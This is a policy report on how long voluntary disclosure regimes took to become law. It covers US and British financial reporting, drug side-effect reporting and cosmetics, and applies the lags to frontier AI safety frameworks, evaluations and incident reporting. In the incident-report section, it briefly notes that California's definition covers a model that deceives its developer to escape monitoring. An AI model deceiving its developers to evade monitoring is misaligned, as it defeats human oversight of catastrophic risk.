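# How long voluntary disclosure takes to become mandatory, and what that implies for frontier AI

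## What counts as a voluntary disclosure regime becoming mandatory?

Risk disclosure means that a company tells the public or an authority about harm its business has done or might do. A bank publishes its debts, a drug maker reports side effects, a power company reports its greenhouse gas emissions, and a retailer warns customers that someone has stolen their data. In each of these fields, some companies disclosed this information before any law required it. Many countries later made disclosure mandatory, and some never have. The length of that delay now matters for artificial intelligence because frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) already publish a good deal about their products' dangers, partly by choice and partly under new laws.

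A *voluntary disclosure regime* is an organised scheme under which firms publish or file information that no law requires them to give. *Conversion* happens when that disclosure becomes a legal duty for a defined group of firms in a defined jurisdiction. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes a conversion in its opening findings. They state that the major AI developers had voluntarily made published safety policies an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so reporting had to become mandatory.

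### From free choice to enforced law

The loosest form of voluntary disclosure is unilateral practice, where one company chooses to publish and is free to change its mind or stop. In September 2023, the US developer Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it tests for and handles dangerous capabilities. *Published company policies*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists nine versions of that policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. Anthropic did not need any outside body's approval for the changes.

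A practice becomes an industry standard when other firms copy it and roughly agree on what it should contain. A public pledge goes a little further because named companies make a promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines the pledges that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company that breaks a pledge damages its reputation but faces few other consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies had done best at keeping earlier promises to mark AI-made content and worst at keeping promises to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

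Official guidance is a government body's description of good disclosure, which firms are free to ignore. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is an example. Guidance does not always follow a pledge, and a regime can skip steps or be at two steps at once.

Disclosure required as a condition of a stock-exchange listing or a government contract binds only firms that want the listing or the contract. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much weaker such a condition is than a government rule. It identified 38 countries that had made companies disclose environmental, social and governance (ESG) information. Government bodies had issued the mandate in 30 of these countries and stock exchanges in eight. Shares became easier to trade after a mandate, and the improvement was almost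 three times as large where a government had issued it. The improvement was also about 50% larger where firms had to comply outright than in the half of the countries where they could "comply or explain", that is, withhold the information if they gave a reason.

The statute comes next, together with the rules that agencies make under it. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law as binding obligations with precise terms that a third party has authority to interpret and apply. Softer arrangements are weaker in one or more of these respects. The definition was written for agreements between states, but it fits domestic disclosure rules reasonably well. For AI rules, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by formal legal status, whatever their practical effect. It treats agency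 rules with the force of law as hard law, but typically not a supervisor's statement of expectations. It counts a voluntary code only if following the code creates a formal presumption that the firm has met a legal duty already in force.

A statute can still go unenforced. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found insider trading laws in 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets, but prosecutions in only 38. Companies' cost of equity capital did not change after a country passed the law, but fell significantly after the first prosecution. Disclosure requirements have a similar weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. Enforcement should therefore be a separate step with its own date, but not the test of when a regime becomes mandatory, because a law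 that every firm obeys may never lead to a prosecution.

### Two lags, and one invented regime

The *lag to enactment* is the number of years from the start of the organised voluntary scheme to the adoption of the law or rule that makes the disclosure compulsory. The *lag to duty* runs from the same start to the first day on which a firm must comply. The gap between the two lags varies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect about three months later, on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The EU's AI Act dates from June 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than a year later, on 2 August 2025.

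An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the definition. Suppose one lift manufacturer starts publishing records of door failures on its lifts in 2000. In 2004 a trade association covering countries A and B launches a common template, and twelve manufacturers agree to use it every year. Country A's stock exchange makes the report a listing condition in 2009. Country A's parliament passes a statute in 2012 that binds large manufacturers from 2014 and small ones from 2017, and the regulator imposes its first fine in 2019. Country B's government adopts a similar rule in 2013, but a court annuls it before the first deadline, and by 2026 nothing has replaced it.

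| What someone might measure | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, listing condition | 2004 | 2009 | 5 |
| Country A, lag to enactment | 2004 | 2012 | 8 |
| Country A, lag to duty, large firms | 2004 | 2014 | 10 |
| Country A, lag to duty, small firms | 2004 | 2017 | 13 |
| Country A, first publisher to large firms' duty | 2000 | 2014 | 14 |
| Country A, first publisher to first fine | 2000 | 2019 | 19 |
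| Country B, any legal duty | 2004 | none by 2026 | at least 22 |

Every row is correct, so people can cite either five years or nineteen for the same lifts in the same country, depending on whether they think the law moves quickly or slowly.

Researchers face the same choices with real data. India's securities regulator required ESG disclosure from the 100 largest listed firms in 2012 and from the top 500 in 2015. Krueger and colleagues dated the mandate to 2015 because their sample covered a broad range of firms, but a study of the largest companies would have reason to use 2012. The date also depends on what must be disclosed. Thirteen of the 38 countries in their study introduced the environmental, social and governance requirements one at a time, and Krueger and colleagues dated each of those mandates from the last requirement introduced.

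### The coding rules

Researchers who study the time until an event, usually a death or a relapse, routinely face this problem. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) recommends first defining four things: the event, the unit of time, the point of entry, and who is at risk of the event at each moment. For disclosure regimes, the unit is the year, and four rules define the other three.

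The lag between voluntary and mandatory disclosure is measured from the first organised scheme rather than the first firm to publish. The date found for a single firm depends on which archives survive, and one firm's practice gives legislators little to copy. For AI safety policies, this choice moves the start from September 2023, when Anthropic published its policy, to May 2024, when the companies at Seoul made their joint promise. The start is usually the hardest date to find. Krueger and colleagues had more trouble identifying voluntary initiatives than mandates, and used the first guideline published within their sample period, which began in 2002. If a country had an older guideline, their start date would be too late and the measured lag would be too short.

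This report gives separate dates for when a disclosure law was enacted and when the duty to disclose took effect. The enactment date shows how long it took to win the political argument. The date the duty took effect matters more to a firm, or to anyone waiting for the information.

Each class of reporter in each jurisdiction counts as a separate case. In the invented example, country A supplies two cases with the same enactment date but different duty dates, and country B supplies a third. Separating cases this way avoids treating a law for a few giant companies as a law for a whole industry. However, cases from the same country are not independent of each other, and a single statute can inflate the count.

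Finally, a law or regulation that is adopted but never comes into force does not count as a conversion. Country B therefore stays in the count as a censored case, one for which only a minimum lag is known. Vetoed bills do not count either, because they were never enacted. California's SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of the 2025 law, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

A listing condition that rests only on an exchange's own authority has its date recorded but does not count as a conversion to mandatory disclosure, which would exclude the eight exchange mandates in the ESG data. A comply-or-explain rule with the force of law does count, but should be labelled as a weaker form. Krueger and colleagues also treat such rules as mandatory, reasoning that having to justify not disclosing still pushes firms to disclose something.

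### Four kinds of AI disclosure

A *model card* is a document that accompanies an AI model and describes its uses, limits and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page record with nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that might affect performance (such as the age or skin type of people in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data, training data, numerical results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its two example cards covered a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. The paper called for results broken down by group, so that a good average would not conceal a system that failed mostly on darker-skinned women. The intended readers ranged from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. The paper also said that the card should not require developers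 to reveal proprietary training techniques. Frontier developers often call their longer versions system cards.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Unlike a model card, which describes an existing model, a framework makes promises about models that may not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that many of these promises take an if-then form, in which the company must respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated level of capability. One threshold in Anthropic's May 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. All twelve described deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a process for updates. Nine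 set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Regulators and outside researchers read these documents. Rival developers also have reason to read them, since *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that one company's precautions achieve less when its competitors do not adopt comparable ones.

The frameworks depend on *capability evaluations*, tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or attack computer systems. In biology, testers may compare a model's answers with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps novices with a task. Developers typically test during training, before release and after release. They commonly test the model before adding safeguards, to learn what it can do, and then assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. A careless test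 can miss an ability that a determined user would find, and only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison addressed the need to draw out a model's full capabilities. The people inside the company who decide on release see the results first. Outsiders generally see a summary, often in a system card.

An *incident report* notifies an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them and finds that the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, count only harm that has happened, while the public AI Incident Database also includes near misses. California's definition mostly requires harm but also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises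 catastrophic risk. A report can be brief. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The European Commission's template has room for more, including when the incident began, ended and came to light, and its likely cause, with the definitive root cause left to a final report. The main readers are officials, though journalists and researchers use the public databases.

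### Who receives the information, and who has to run the tests

A law can make disclosure compulsory without the public learning anything new. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Their evaluation results go in the technical documentation, which authorities receive on request, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. In California, large developers must publish their frameworks, but they send their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The legislature exempted both those assessments and incident reports from the state's public records law.

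A confidential filing does not replace a public document, although there are good reasons for confidentiality. A company may describe a security failure more frankly to an official than to its competitors, and some details would help an attacker. But if firms have been publishing test results voluntarily and a law then requires them to file the results privately, only disclosure to the authority has become mandatory. Each case therefore needs to name the recipient as well as the date.

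A duty to report test results also differs from a duty to run tests. If a law requires a company to disclose only the results it has, a company that runs no tests has nothing to disclose, and the law may even discourage testing. Article 55 of the EU AI Act avoids this problem by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. California's approach is less direct. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, follow that framework, and publish summaries of the assessments, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A promise to run a particular test therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework, but the developer chooses which tests to promise.

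## How long did company financial disclosure take to become mandatory?

Voluntary disclosure has a longer history for company accounts than for drug side effects, greenhouse gas emissions or data breaches. In the United States, an organised scheme for publishing accounts existed for about 40 years before federal law required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish theirs. Large companies whose shares traded elsewhere were exempt for another 30 years.

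### What a stock exchange could demand

In 1866 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) asked the Delaware, Lackawanna & Western Railroad about the shares and debt it had issued. The railroad's president refused to provide the information, replying, "We make no reports and publish no statements," according to Time magazine.

Railroads had to disclose their finances before most other companies did. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 let a new federal commission require annual reports from railroads that crossed state lines. Manufacturers did not have to file such reports, although more and more of them were selling shares to the public. Many of their officers argued that publishing revenues and profit margins would help competitors, and some complained about the cost of preparing and auditing accounts.

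In 1895 the exchange recommended, but did not require, that every listed company send its shareholders an annual report containing a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes) and an income statement (what it earned and spent). From about 1900, the exchange made new applicants for a listing agree to publish annual accounts, but companies already listed had signed no such agreement. From 1885 to 1910, the exchange also ran an Unlisted Department, where brokers could trade the shares of companies that supplied no accounts. American Sugar Refining, one of the country's largest industrial companies, traded there.

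In *Corporate Disclosure in a Voluntary Reporting Environment*, Namkoong and Hilt examined the entries in Moody's Manual, a directory for investors, for all 191 firms with stock listed on the exchange in 1900. They found that the amount firms disclosed varied widely, both between companies and between industries.

The exchange's terms became much stricter over the next three decades. One agreement reprinted in *The work of the Stock Exchange*, apparently written for investment trusts, required a company to name the securities it held, give their total cost and market value, and attach a public accountant's certificate to its annual statements. Companies accepted such terms because they gained from them. *Financial History* (2016) describes the exchange as solving a collective action problem: investors who trust the exchange's rules do not have to inspect each company's books themselves, so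 they pay more for the company's shares.

However, the exchange's main penalty, suspending or delisting a company's shares, was awkward to use because it made the shares harder to sell and so hurt the shareholders the rules were supposed to protect.

State governments began by regulating people who sold dubious shares door to door. Kansas passed the first comprehensive "blue sky" law in 1911, named after promoters who would supposedly sell shares in the blue sky. A company needed a permit from the state's bank commissioner before selling securities in Kansas, and the commissioner could refuse if the terms looked unfair. By 1933 every state except Nevada had a similar law. Many of these laws exempted securities listed on the big exchanges, and a promoter could get around them by selling through the mail from another state. They mainly controlled permission to sell and did not require established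 companies across the country to publish annual accounts, so they do not count here as making the exchange's scheme mandatory.

### The crash and the federal Acts

Share prices collapsed in October 1929, and by July 1932 the Dow Jones industrial average had lost almost 90% of its peak value. The Senate began investigating the stock market that year, and the investigation became famous after Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, took over as chief counsel in January 1933. Pecora found, among other things, that National City Company, the securities arm of one of the country's largest banks, had sold Peruvian government bonds to the public without disclosing internal reports that Peru was a bad credit risk.

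Congress passed the first of two laws, the Securities Act, while the hearings were still going on, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 27 May 1933. It required a company offering new securities to the public to register them with the federal government and give buyers a prospectus, a document describing the business and its finances. Investors could sue over false statements in the registration documents. These requirements took effect within about two months, but they covered only new offerings, so a company that had sold its shares in 1925 and needed no more money could continue to publish nothing. The Act also exempted several kinds of securities, including those of governments and banks.

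The second law covered companies whose shares were already trading, and the exchange fought it. In March 1934 the exchange's president, Richard Whitney, was still answering questions, and he produced volumes of members' replies to a questionnaire it had sent them (US Senate, *Stock Exchange Practices*, 1934). Roosevelt signed the Securities Exchange Act on 6 June 1934. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies listed on a national exchange to register and then file regular reports. The first annual reports date from 1935 (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S*, 2026). The SEC later used powers from the two Acts to write rules on cyber incidents and climate risk.

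The 1934 Act's reporting duty did not cover companies whose shares traded "over the counter", which then meant through dealers who quoted prices by telephone and on printed sheets. This gave companies a reason to stay off the exchanges. In 1936 Congress began requiring periodic reports from unlisted companies that registered large new offerings, but companies that raised no new money were still exempt. The SEC asked Congress to cover them in 1946, but bills to do so failed for more than a decade.

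They finally succeeded after the SEC conducted a large study of the securities markets from 1961 to 1963. The Securities Acts Amendments, signed on 20 August 1964, extended registration and reporting to over-the-counter companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders, a threshold that fell to 500 in 1966. The first of these companies had to register in 1965. Smaller over-the-counter companies remained exempt, and the law treated banks and many insurers separately.

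### Counting the years

The American count starts in 1895, when the exchange sent every listed company a recommendation describing what to publish. The count excludes the exchange's 1866 request, which went to one railroad and produced nothing. The British figures in the table start from a scheme introduced in 1856, explained below.

| Who had to disclose | Scheme began | Law adopted | Duty began | Lag to enactment | Lag to duty |
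|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies listed on an exchange | 1895 | 1934 | 1935 | 39 years | 40 years |
| Large unlisted US companies | 1895 | 1964 | 1965 | 69 years | 70 years |
| British companies, audited balance sheet for shareholders | 1856 | 1900 | 1901 | 44 years | 45 years |
| British public companies, balance sheet on public file | 1856 | 1907 | 1908 | 51 years | 52 years |

The figure for listed American companies is fairly reliable, though starting from the 1866 request would make the two lags 68 and 69 years, and counting the listing agreements of about 1900 as mandatory would give a lag of only five years. The figure for unlisted companies is less certain because the exchange had addressed its recommendation to listed companies, and nobody ran a comparable scheme for the rest. But Congress certainly took 30 years to extend to unlisted companies a duty it had already written,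 tested and enforced on listed ones.

In both American cases, almost all of the delay came before Congress passed a law, and companies then had about a year to comply. A long wait for a law therefore need not mean a long wait afterwards. Congress made little progress towards a statute for most of the 39 years from 1895 to 1934, then passed two Acts within 13 months of each other, in the middle of a depression.

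### Britain required accounts, then stopped

Britain began with a statute, the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required companies registered under it to prepare a "full and fair" balance sheet, have auditors examine it, present it to shareholders and file it with a public registrar. The Act did not specify what a balance sheet should contain, and the registrar had little power to pursue companies that filed uninformative balance sheets or none.

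Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856. Robert Lowe, the minister responsible, thought shareholders and directors should decide between themselves how to handle accounts. The new Act moved the accounting provisions into model articles, a default constitution that a company could replace with its own, so any company could opt out of giving its shareholders a balance sheet. The model articles were an organised voluntary scheme with an unusually clear starting date, and a rare case of a voluntary scheme replacing a mandatory one.

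Parliament restored the duty in stages, starting with industries where failures had done particular damage or where companies had local monopolies. Railways had to publish accounts in a standard form from 1868, and life insurers from the early 1870s. The Companies Act of 1900 made every registered company appoint an auditor, who had to report to shareholders on the balance sheet. An Act of 1907 required public companies to file a balance sheet with the registrar, where anyone could read it, but exempted private companies. Neither Act required a profit and loss account. Companies had to present one to shareholders only after further legislation in 1928, more than 80 years after the first Act. American exchange officials had recommended that companies provide this information in 1895.

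The reversal matters more to a forecaster than the exact lags. The 1844 duty lasted 12 years, and the regime that replaced it lasted 44. Someone who stopped counting in 1850 would have recorded British accounts as permanently mandatory, with no delay.

### Did the law add anything?

*Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), by George Benston, argues roughly that companies were already publishing nearly everything the 1934 Act demanded, which would make the date disclosure became mandatory less important. By his count, every company on the NYSE was publishing a balance sheet and its net income by 1926, and 82% had an outside auditor. The main gap was sales, which about 38% of the companies he studied did not disclose before the Act forced them to.

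Benston used that gap to test whether compulsory disclosure gave investors valuable new information. If it did, the share prices of the companies that had been withholding their sales should have moved differently from those of the other companies around the time the Act passed and the first filings arrived. He adjusted each company's monthly returns for market movements and compared the two groups. He found no significant difference and concluded that the disclosure requirements had brought investors no measurable benefit.

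In 1964, the economist George Stigler had reached a similar conclusion about the 1933 Act. He compared new shares issued in the 1920s with those issued after the Second World War, and found that buyers had fared little better under the SEC than before it existed.

Irwin Friend and Randolph Westerfield challenged Benston's analysis in the same journal in 1975. Benston's design has a serious limitation, because the Act also imposed new obligations on companies that already published sales, including a legal duty to the government where there had been only a contract with an exchange. If those obligations made all listed shares safer to buy, both groups would have gained, and comparing them would not reveal the benefit. Sales are also a narrow measure of disclosure, since a company can publish its sales figure and still mislead investors about its debts or its directors' dealings.

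Historians challenged the premise that voluntary disclosure had been good enough. Seligman argues that Stigler and later critics underestimated both the evidence of fraud before the Acts and the need for public confidence in the market. The debate continues. Legal History Blog's *Horton on Disclosures before '33* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Paul Mahoney, who relied on the exchange's rules from the 1920s to call stories of poor disclosure "demonstrably wrong". Rules alone are weak evidence of what companies actually printed. *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System* (Horton, 2017) examines prospectuses from before the Securities Act and supports the federal mandate.

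The 1964 amendments offer a better test, because they changed the law for over-the-counter companies but not for exchange-listed companies, which had been filing reports since the 1930s. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared over-the-counter companies with listed companies of similar size and similar book value relative to market price.

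Between the first proposal and the date the law took force, shares in the over-the-counter companies with the most to change returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than those in the comparison group, after adjustment for standard risk factors. Other events could have affected returns over such a long period. Shares in the most affected companies also rose by about an extra 3.5% in the few weeks around the announcement that each had begun to comply, which is harder to attribute to other events.

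Although disclosure made a company worth at least a tenth more, managers may have chosen not to disclose voluntarily because they and other insiders benefited from secrecy. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain was a transfer from insiders, but they suggest that disclosure also pushed managers to focus on shareholder value. Managers may also have had less reason to disclose voluntarily because investors value a voluntary report less than a compulsory one, knowing that the company can stop publishing as soon as the news turns bad.

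Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found a much worse result among very small companies in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005). They studied the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic service that displayed dealers' prices for unlisted shares. Until 1999 a company could appear on it without filing anything with the SEC. A new rule, phased in over the following year, removed companies that did not file. More than 2,600 companies, about three quarters of those that had not been filing, left the board rather than start. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, a rival quotation service with no filing requirement, where their shares were harder to trade.

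After the change, companies that had been filing all along saw their share prices rise and their shares become permanently easier to trade, even though the rule required nothing new of them. Bushee and Leuz interpret this as a spillover, with investors trusting the whole board more once the companies that didn't file were gone. Benston's comparison would have missed this kind of benefit.

Benston's result and the 1964 result are compatible. Benston studied companies that an exchange was already pressing for accounts, so the law had less effect on them. It had a substantial effect on over-the-counter companies, which faced no such pressure and which Congress covered last. The Bulletin Board shows the limit of extending the requirement further, since a company can escape a duty attached to a particular marketplace by leaving it, and the cost of filing may give a small company good reason to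 do so.

### The quarterly reporting proposal

American financial reporting became more frequent in steps. Hoang and colleagues date annual reports from 1935, quarterly reports for some companies from 1946, half-yearly reports from 1955 and the present quarterly rule from 1970. The last step followed an internal SEC study, Wheat (1969), which recommended replacing two older forms with a new quarterly one, the 10-Q. The SEC is now considering whether to relax part of this system.

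President Donald Trump called for half-yearly reports on 15 September 2025, saying this would save companies money and let managers focus on running their businesses, according to Law360's *Ending Quarterly Reporting Would Erode Investor Protection*. On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of three quarterly ones. The annual report would remain compulsory, and only the timing of reports would change, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *SEC proposes making quarterly reporting optional*.

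When the SEC asked for views on reporting frequency in 2018, it received nearly 100 letters, which fell into two main camps, according to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022). Its later plan to make quarterly reports optional had drawn more than 170,000 original letters by 8 August 2026, and 99.5% of them opposed it, according to a count by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The letters are not a reliable measure of overall public opinion, because people who like a deregulatory proposal seldom write. Still, far fewer people were defending quarterly reports before someone proposed making them optional.

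Many companies that choose half-yearly reporting would probably still publish quarterly figures, at least at first, partly because regular figures help them raise money and buy back shares, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 and scrapped the rule in 2014, but barely 10% of listed companies stopped reporting quarterly, according to research cited by the investment firm Investcentre. The content of British updates did become less predictable, with some now highly detailed and others only a single line.

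That loss of uniformity may be the greater harm. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News So Why Keep It* points out that investors usually learn a company's earnings before the quarterly filing arrives, but that the filing gives them a standardised, reviewed record for comparing companies. It nevertheless favours making the filing optional rather than abolishing it. A group of professors at the Wharton business school, however, argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC has overstated the benefits of its plan and understated the harms.

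As of early December 2026, companies must still report quarterly. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) is only a proposed rule, and the commissioners would have to vote again to adopt it. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Plan Advances to White House for Review* (2026), SEC rules have historically taken about 18 months to go from proposal to final version. That pace would put a decision around November 2027, although SEC chairman Paul Atkins has promised to move faster.

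## How long did reporting of drug side effects take to become mandatory?

The United States began requiring drug makers to report side effects about nine years after the first organised voluntary scheme, a much shorter gap than for listed companies' published accounts. Makers of cosmetics and many non-prescription drugs did not have to report side effects for about half a century. Doctors, who are often the first to notice a side effect, still have no general duty to report one in the United States or Britain.

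Reports matter because a medicine goes on sale before anyone knows all the harm it can do. *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drugs* (1982), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reported that between 620 and 3,280 patients typically took a new drug before its approval. Researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, because the chance that all 3,000 escape it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Rarer reactions usually come to light only when many more people take the drug, and only if somebody reports them. People can report a reaction they suspect the drug caused without having to prove it.

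### Chloramphenicol and thalidomide

In 1952 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, investigated the antibiotic chloramphenicol and found that it had caused nearly 180 cases of blood disease, many of them fatal. Congress passed no law in response. In 1954, according to an FDA timeline, the agency recruited hospital pharmacists and medical record librarians to a voluntary programme for reporting drug reactions. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, joined the programme later. It also started its own registry of drug-related blood disorders in the 1950s and later widened it to other reactions. This report measures the time to mandatory reporting from the start of the FDA's programme, and starting from the registry instead would change the result by only a year or two.

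These schemes relied on reports from hospitals and doctors, and manufacturers had no organised scheme of their own. The American lag therefore starts in the year when hospitals and doctors, rather than manufacturers, began reporting. That starting point fits the definition less closely than the stock exchange's recommendation to listed companies.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, but his bill was making little progress when news of thalidomide reached the American public. Thalidomide was a sedative that manufacturers also promoted for morning sickness. *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (Metters et al., 2004) estimates that about 10,000 babies worldwide were born with malformed limbs, more than 500 of them in Britain. The manufacturer at first strongly denied any connection. William McBride,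 an Australian doctor, raised the alarm in a letter to the *Lancet* in 1961. He had seen malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with the usual 1.5%, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*.

Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had held up thalidomide's approval in the United States, where the FDA links 17 cases of birth defects to the drug. Kefauver reintroduced his bill with safety provisions that the agency had drafted. Both houses of Congress passed it unanimously on 2 October 1962, and President John F. Kennedy signed it eight days later.

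The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, best known for making companies prove that a drug works before they sell it, also required manufacturers to keep records of adverse events and report them promptly, according to the FDA's history of the law. The reporting duty took effect in 1963. Thalidomide led to the statute within a year of its withdrawal, even though it did most of its damage abroad. Chloramphenicol had harmed Americans directly but led only to a voluntary programme.

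The FDA later defined "promptly" more tightly. Its revised 1985 rules gave manufacturers 15 working days to report a reaction that was both serious and missing from the drug's label, and since 1998 the limit has been 15 calendar days. Manufacturers include other reactions in periodic reports.

Manufacturers soon supplied most of the FDA's reports of side effects. In 1978 they sent 9,143 of the 11,259 reports it received, while doctors, pharmacists and dentists sent 1,335 directly, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. But the manufacturers got most of their reports from doctors, who did not have to report side effects to anyone. Mandatory reporting by manufacturers therefore depended on voluntary reporting by doctors.

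### The Yellow Card and the Medicines Act

Britain had no formal system for monitoring drug safety before thalidomide. In June 1963 ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which had no legal powers. Drug companies agreed to submit new products to it, and those first marketed from 1964 onwards generally went through this voluntary check, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament.

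On 4 May 1964 the committee's chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for prompt reports of any "untoward condition in a patient" that a drug might have caused. Doctors reported on reply-paid yellow cards, which gave the Yellow Card scheme its name. Within the scheme's first year, the committee was receiving up to 100 cards a week.

The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced the companies' voluntary arrangement with compulsory licensing, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts. The UK Government's *The Medicines (Standard Provisions for Licences and Certificates) Regulations 1971* (1971) set out licence holders' duties in detail and came into force on 1 July 1971. Licensing began two months later, for products marketed after 1 September, according to Hansard (1975). A licence holder had to record every report it knew of that linked its product to an adverse effect, let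 inspectors copy the records, and send copies if the authority asked. It also had to tell the authority at once about anything that cast doubt on the safety evidence behind its licence.

This duty was weaker than the American one, because a company could keep routine reports in its files until an official asked for them. But it covered more products, since the 1971 regulations applied the same record-keeping terms to medicines already on sale. *Drug Safety Control in the UK* (1971) explains that these medicines received a "licence of right" without any fresh check of their safety, quality or effectiveness. Thousands of them stayed in use on that basis, and officials did not finish reviewing them until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*.

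### Products the American law left out

The 1962 reporting duty applied to drugs that had gone through the FDA's application process. Many non-prescription drugs in the United States never go through it. Under a review that began in 1972, the FDA sets conditions for whole classes of ingredients, and a company that meets them can sell its product without an individual approval. The 1962 duty therefore did not require such a company to file a report when it learned that its painkiller had put someone in hospital.

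Congress closed this gap with the Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2006. Since December 2007, companies have had to report serious events within 15 business days. As in 1962, much of the pressure for the law came from a scandal over a different kind of product, in this case dietary supplements. In 2002 Metabolife, which sold diet pills containing the stimulant ephedra, gave the FDA records of more than 14,000 health complaints.

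In the early 1970s the FDA set up a voluntary scheme for cosmetics makers to register their factories, list their ingredients and file customer complaints. It had no power to require any of this. A 2016 case shows how little the agency might learn without that power. It had received 127 reports of hair loss and other reactions from users of WEN by Chaz Dean hair conditioners. Its inspectors then learned that the companies behind the products had received more than 21,000 complaints.

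The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act became law in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. Since 29 December 2023, it has required companies to report serious adverse events linked to their cosmetics within 15 business days.

### Why companies and not doctors?

Drug regulators have far more power over companies than over doctors. A company needs the regulator's permission to sell each new drug, and the regulator can inspect the company's files or withdraw the drug. American doctors get their licences from state medical boards, and British doctors get theirs from the General Medical Council. A drug regulator would therefore need new powers or another body's help to punish a doctor for not reporting side effects.

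It would also be hard to prove that a doctor had broken such a law. Metters and colleagues rejected a compulsory scheme partly because it would require doctors to report a suspicion, and any doctor could deny having had one. A company's duty, by contrast, begins when it receives a letter or telephone call, and an inspector can compare the complaints in the company's files with the reports it has sent. By 1982 American manufacturers had to report reactions whether or not they believed the drug was responsible, so they could not excuse a missing report by saying they had not suspected the drug.

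British officials also feared that compulsion would damage trust. In his 1964 letter, Dunlop promised doctors that their reports would stay confidential, and that ministers would never use them for discipline or to question the cost of prescriptions. The United States' voluntary aviation reporting system offers pilots similar protections. Doctors may be reporting reactions to drugs they prescribed themselves, and a legal duty might encourage them to report as little as the law allowed. In 1983, a working party on the Yellow Card scheme advised against a statutory duty to report. It also advised against paying doctors, because it thought a large fee would attract trivial reports and a small one would make no difference.

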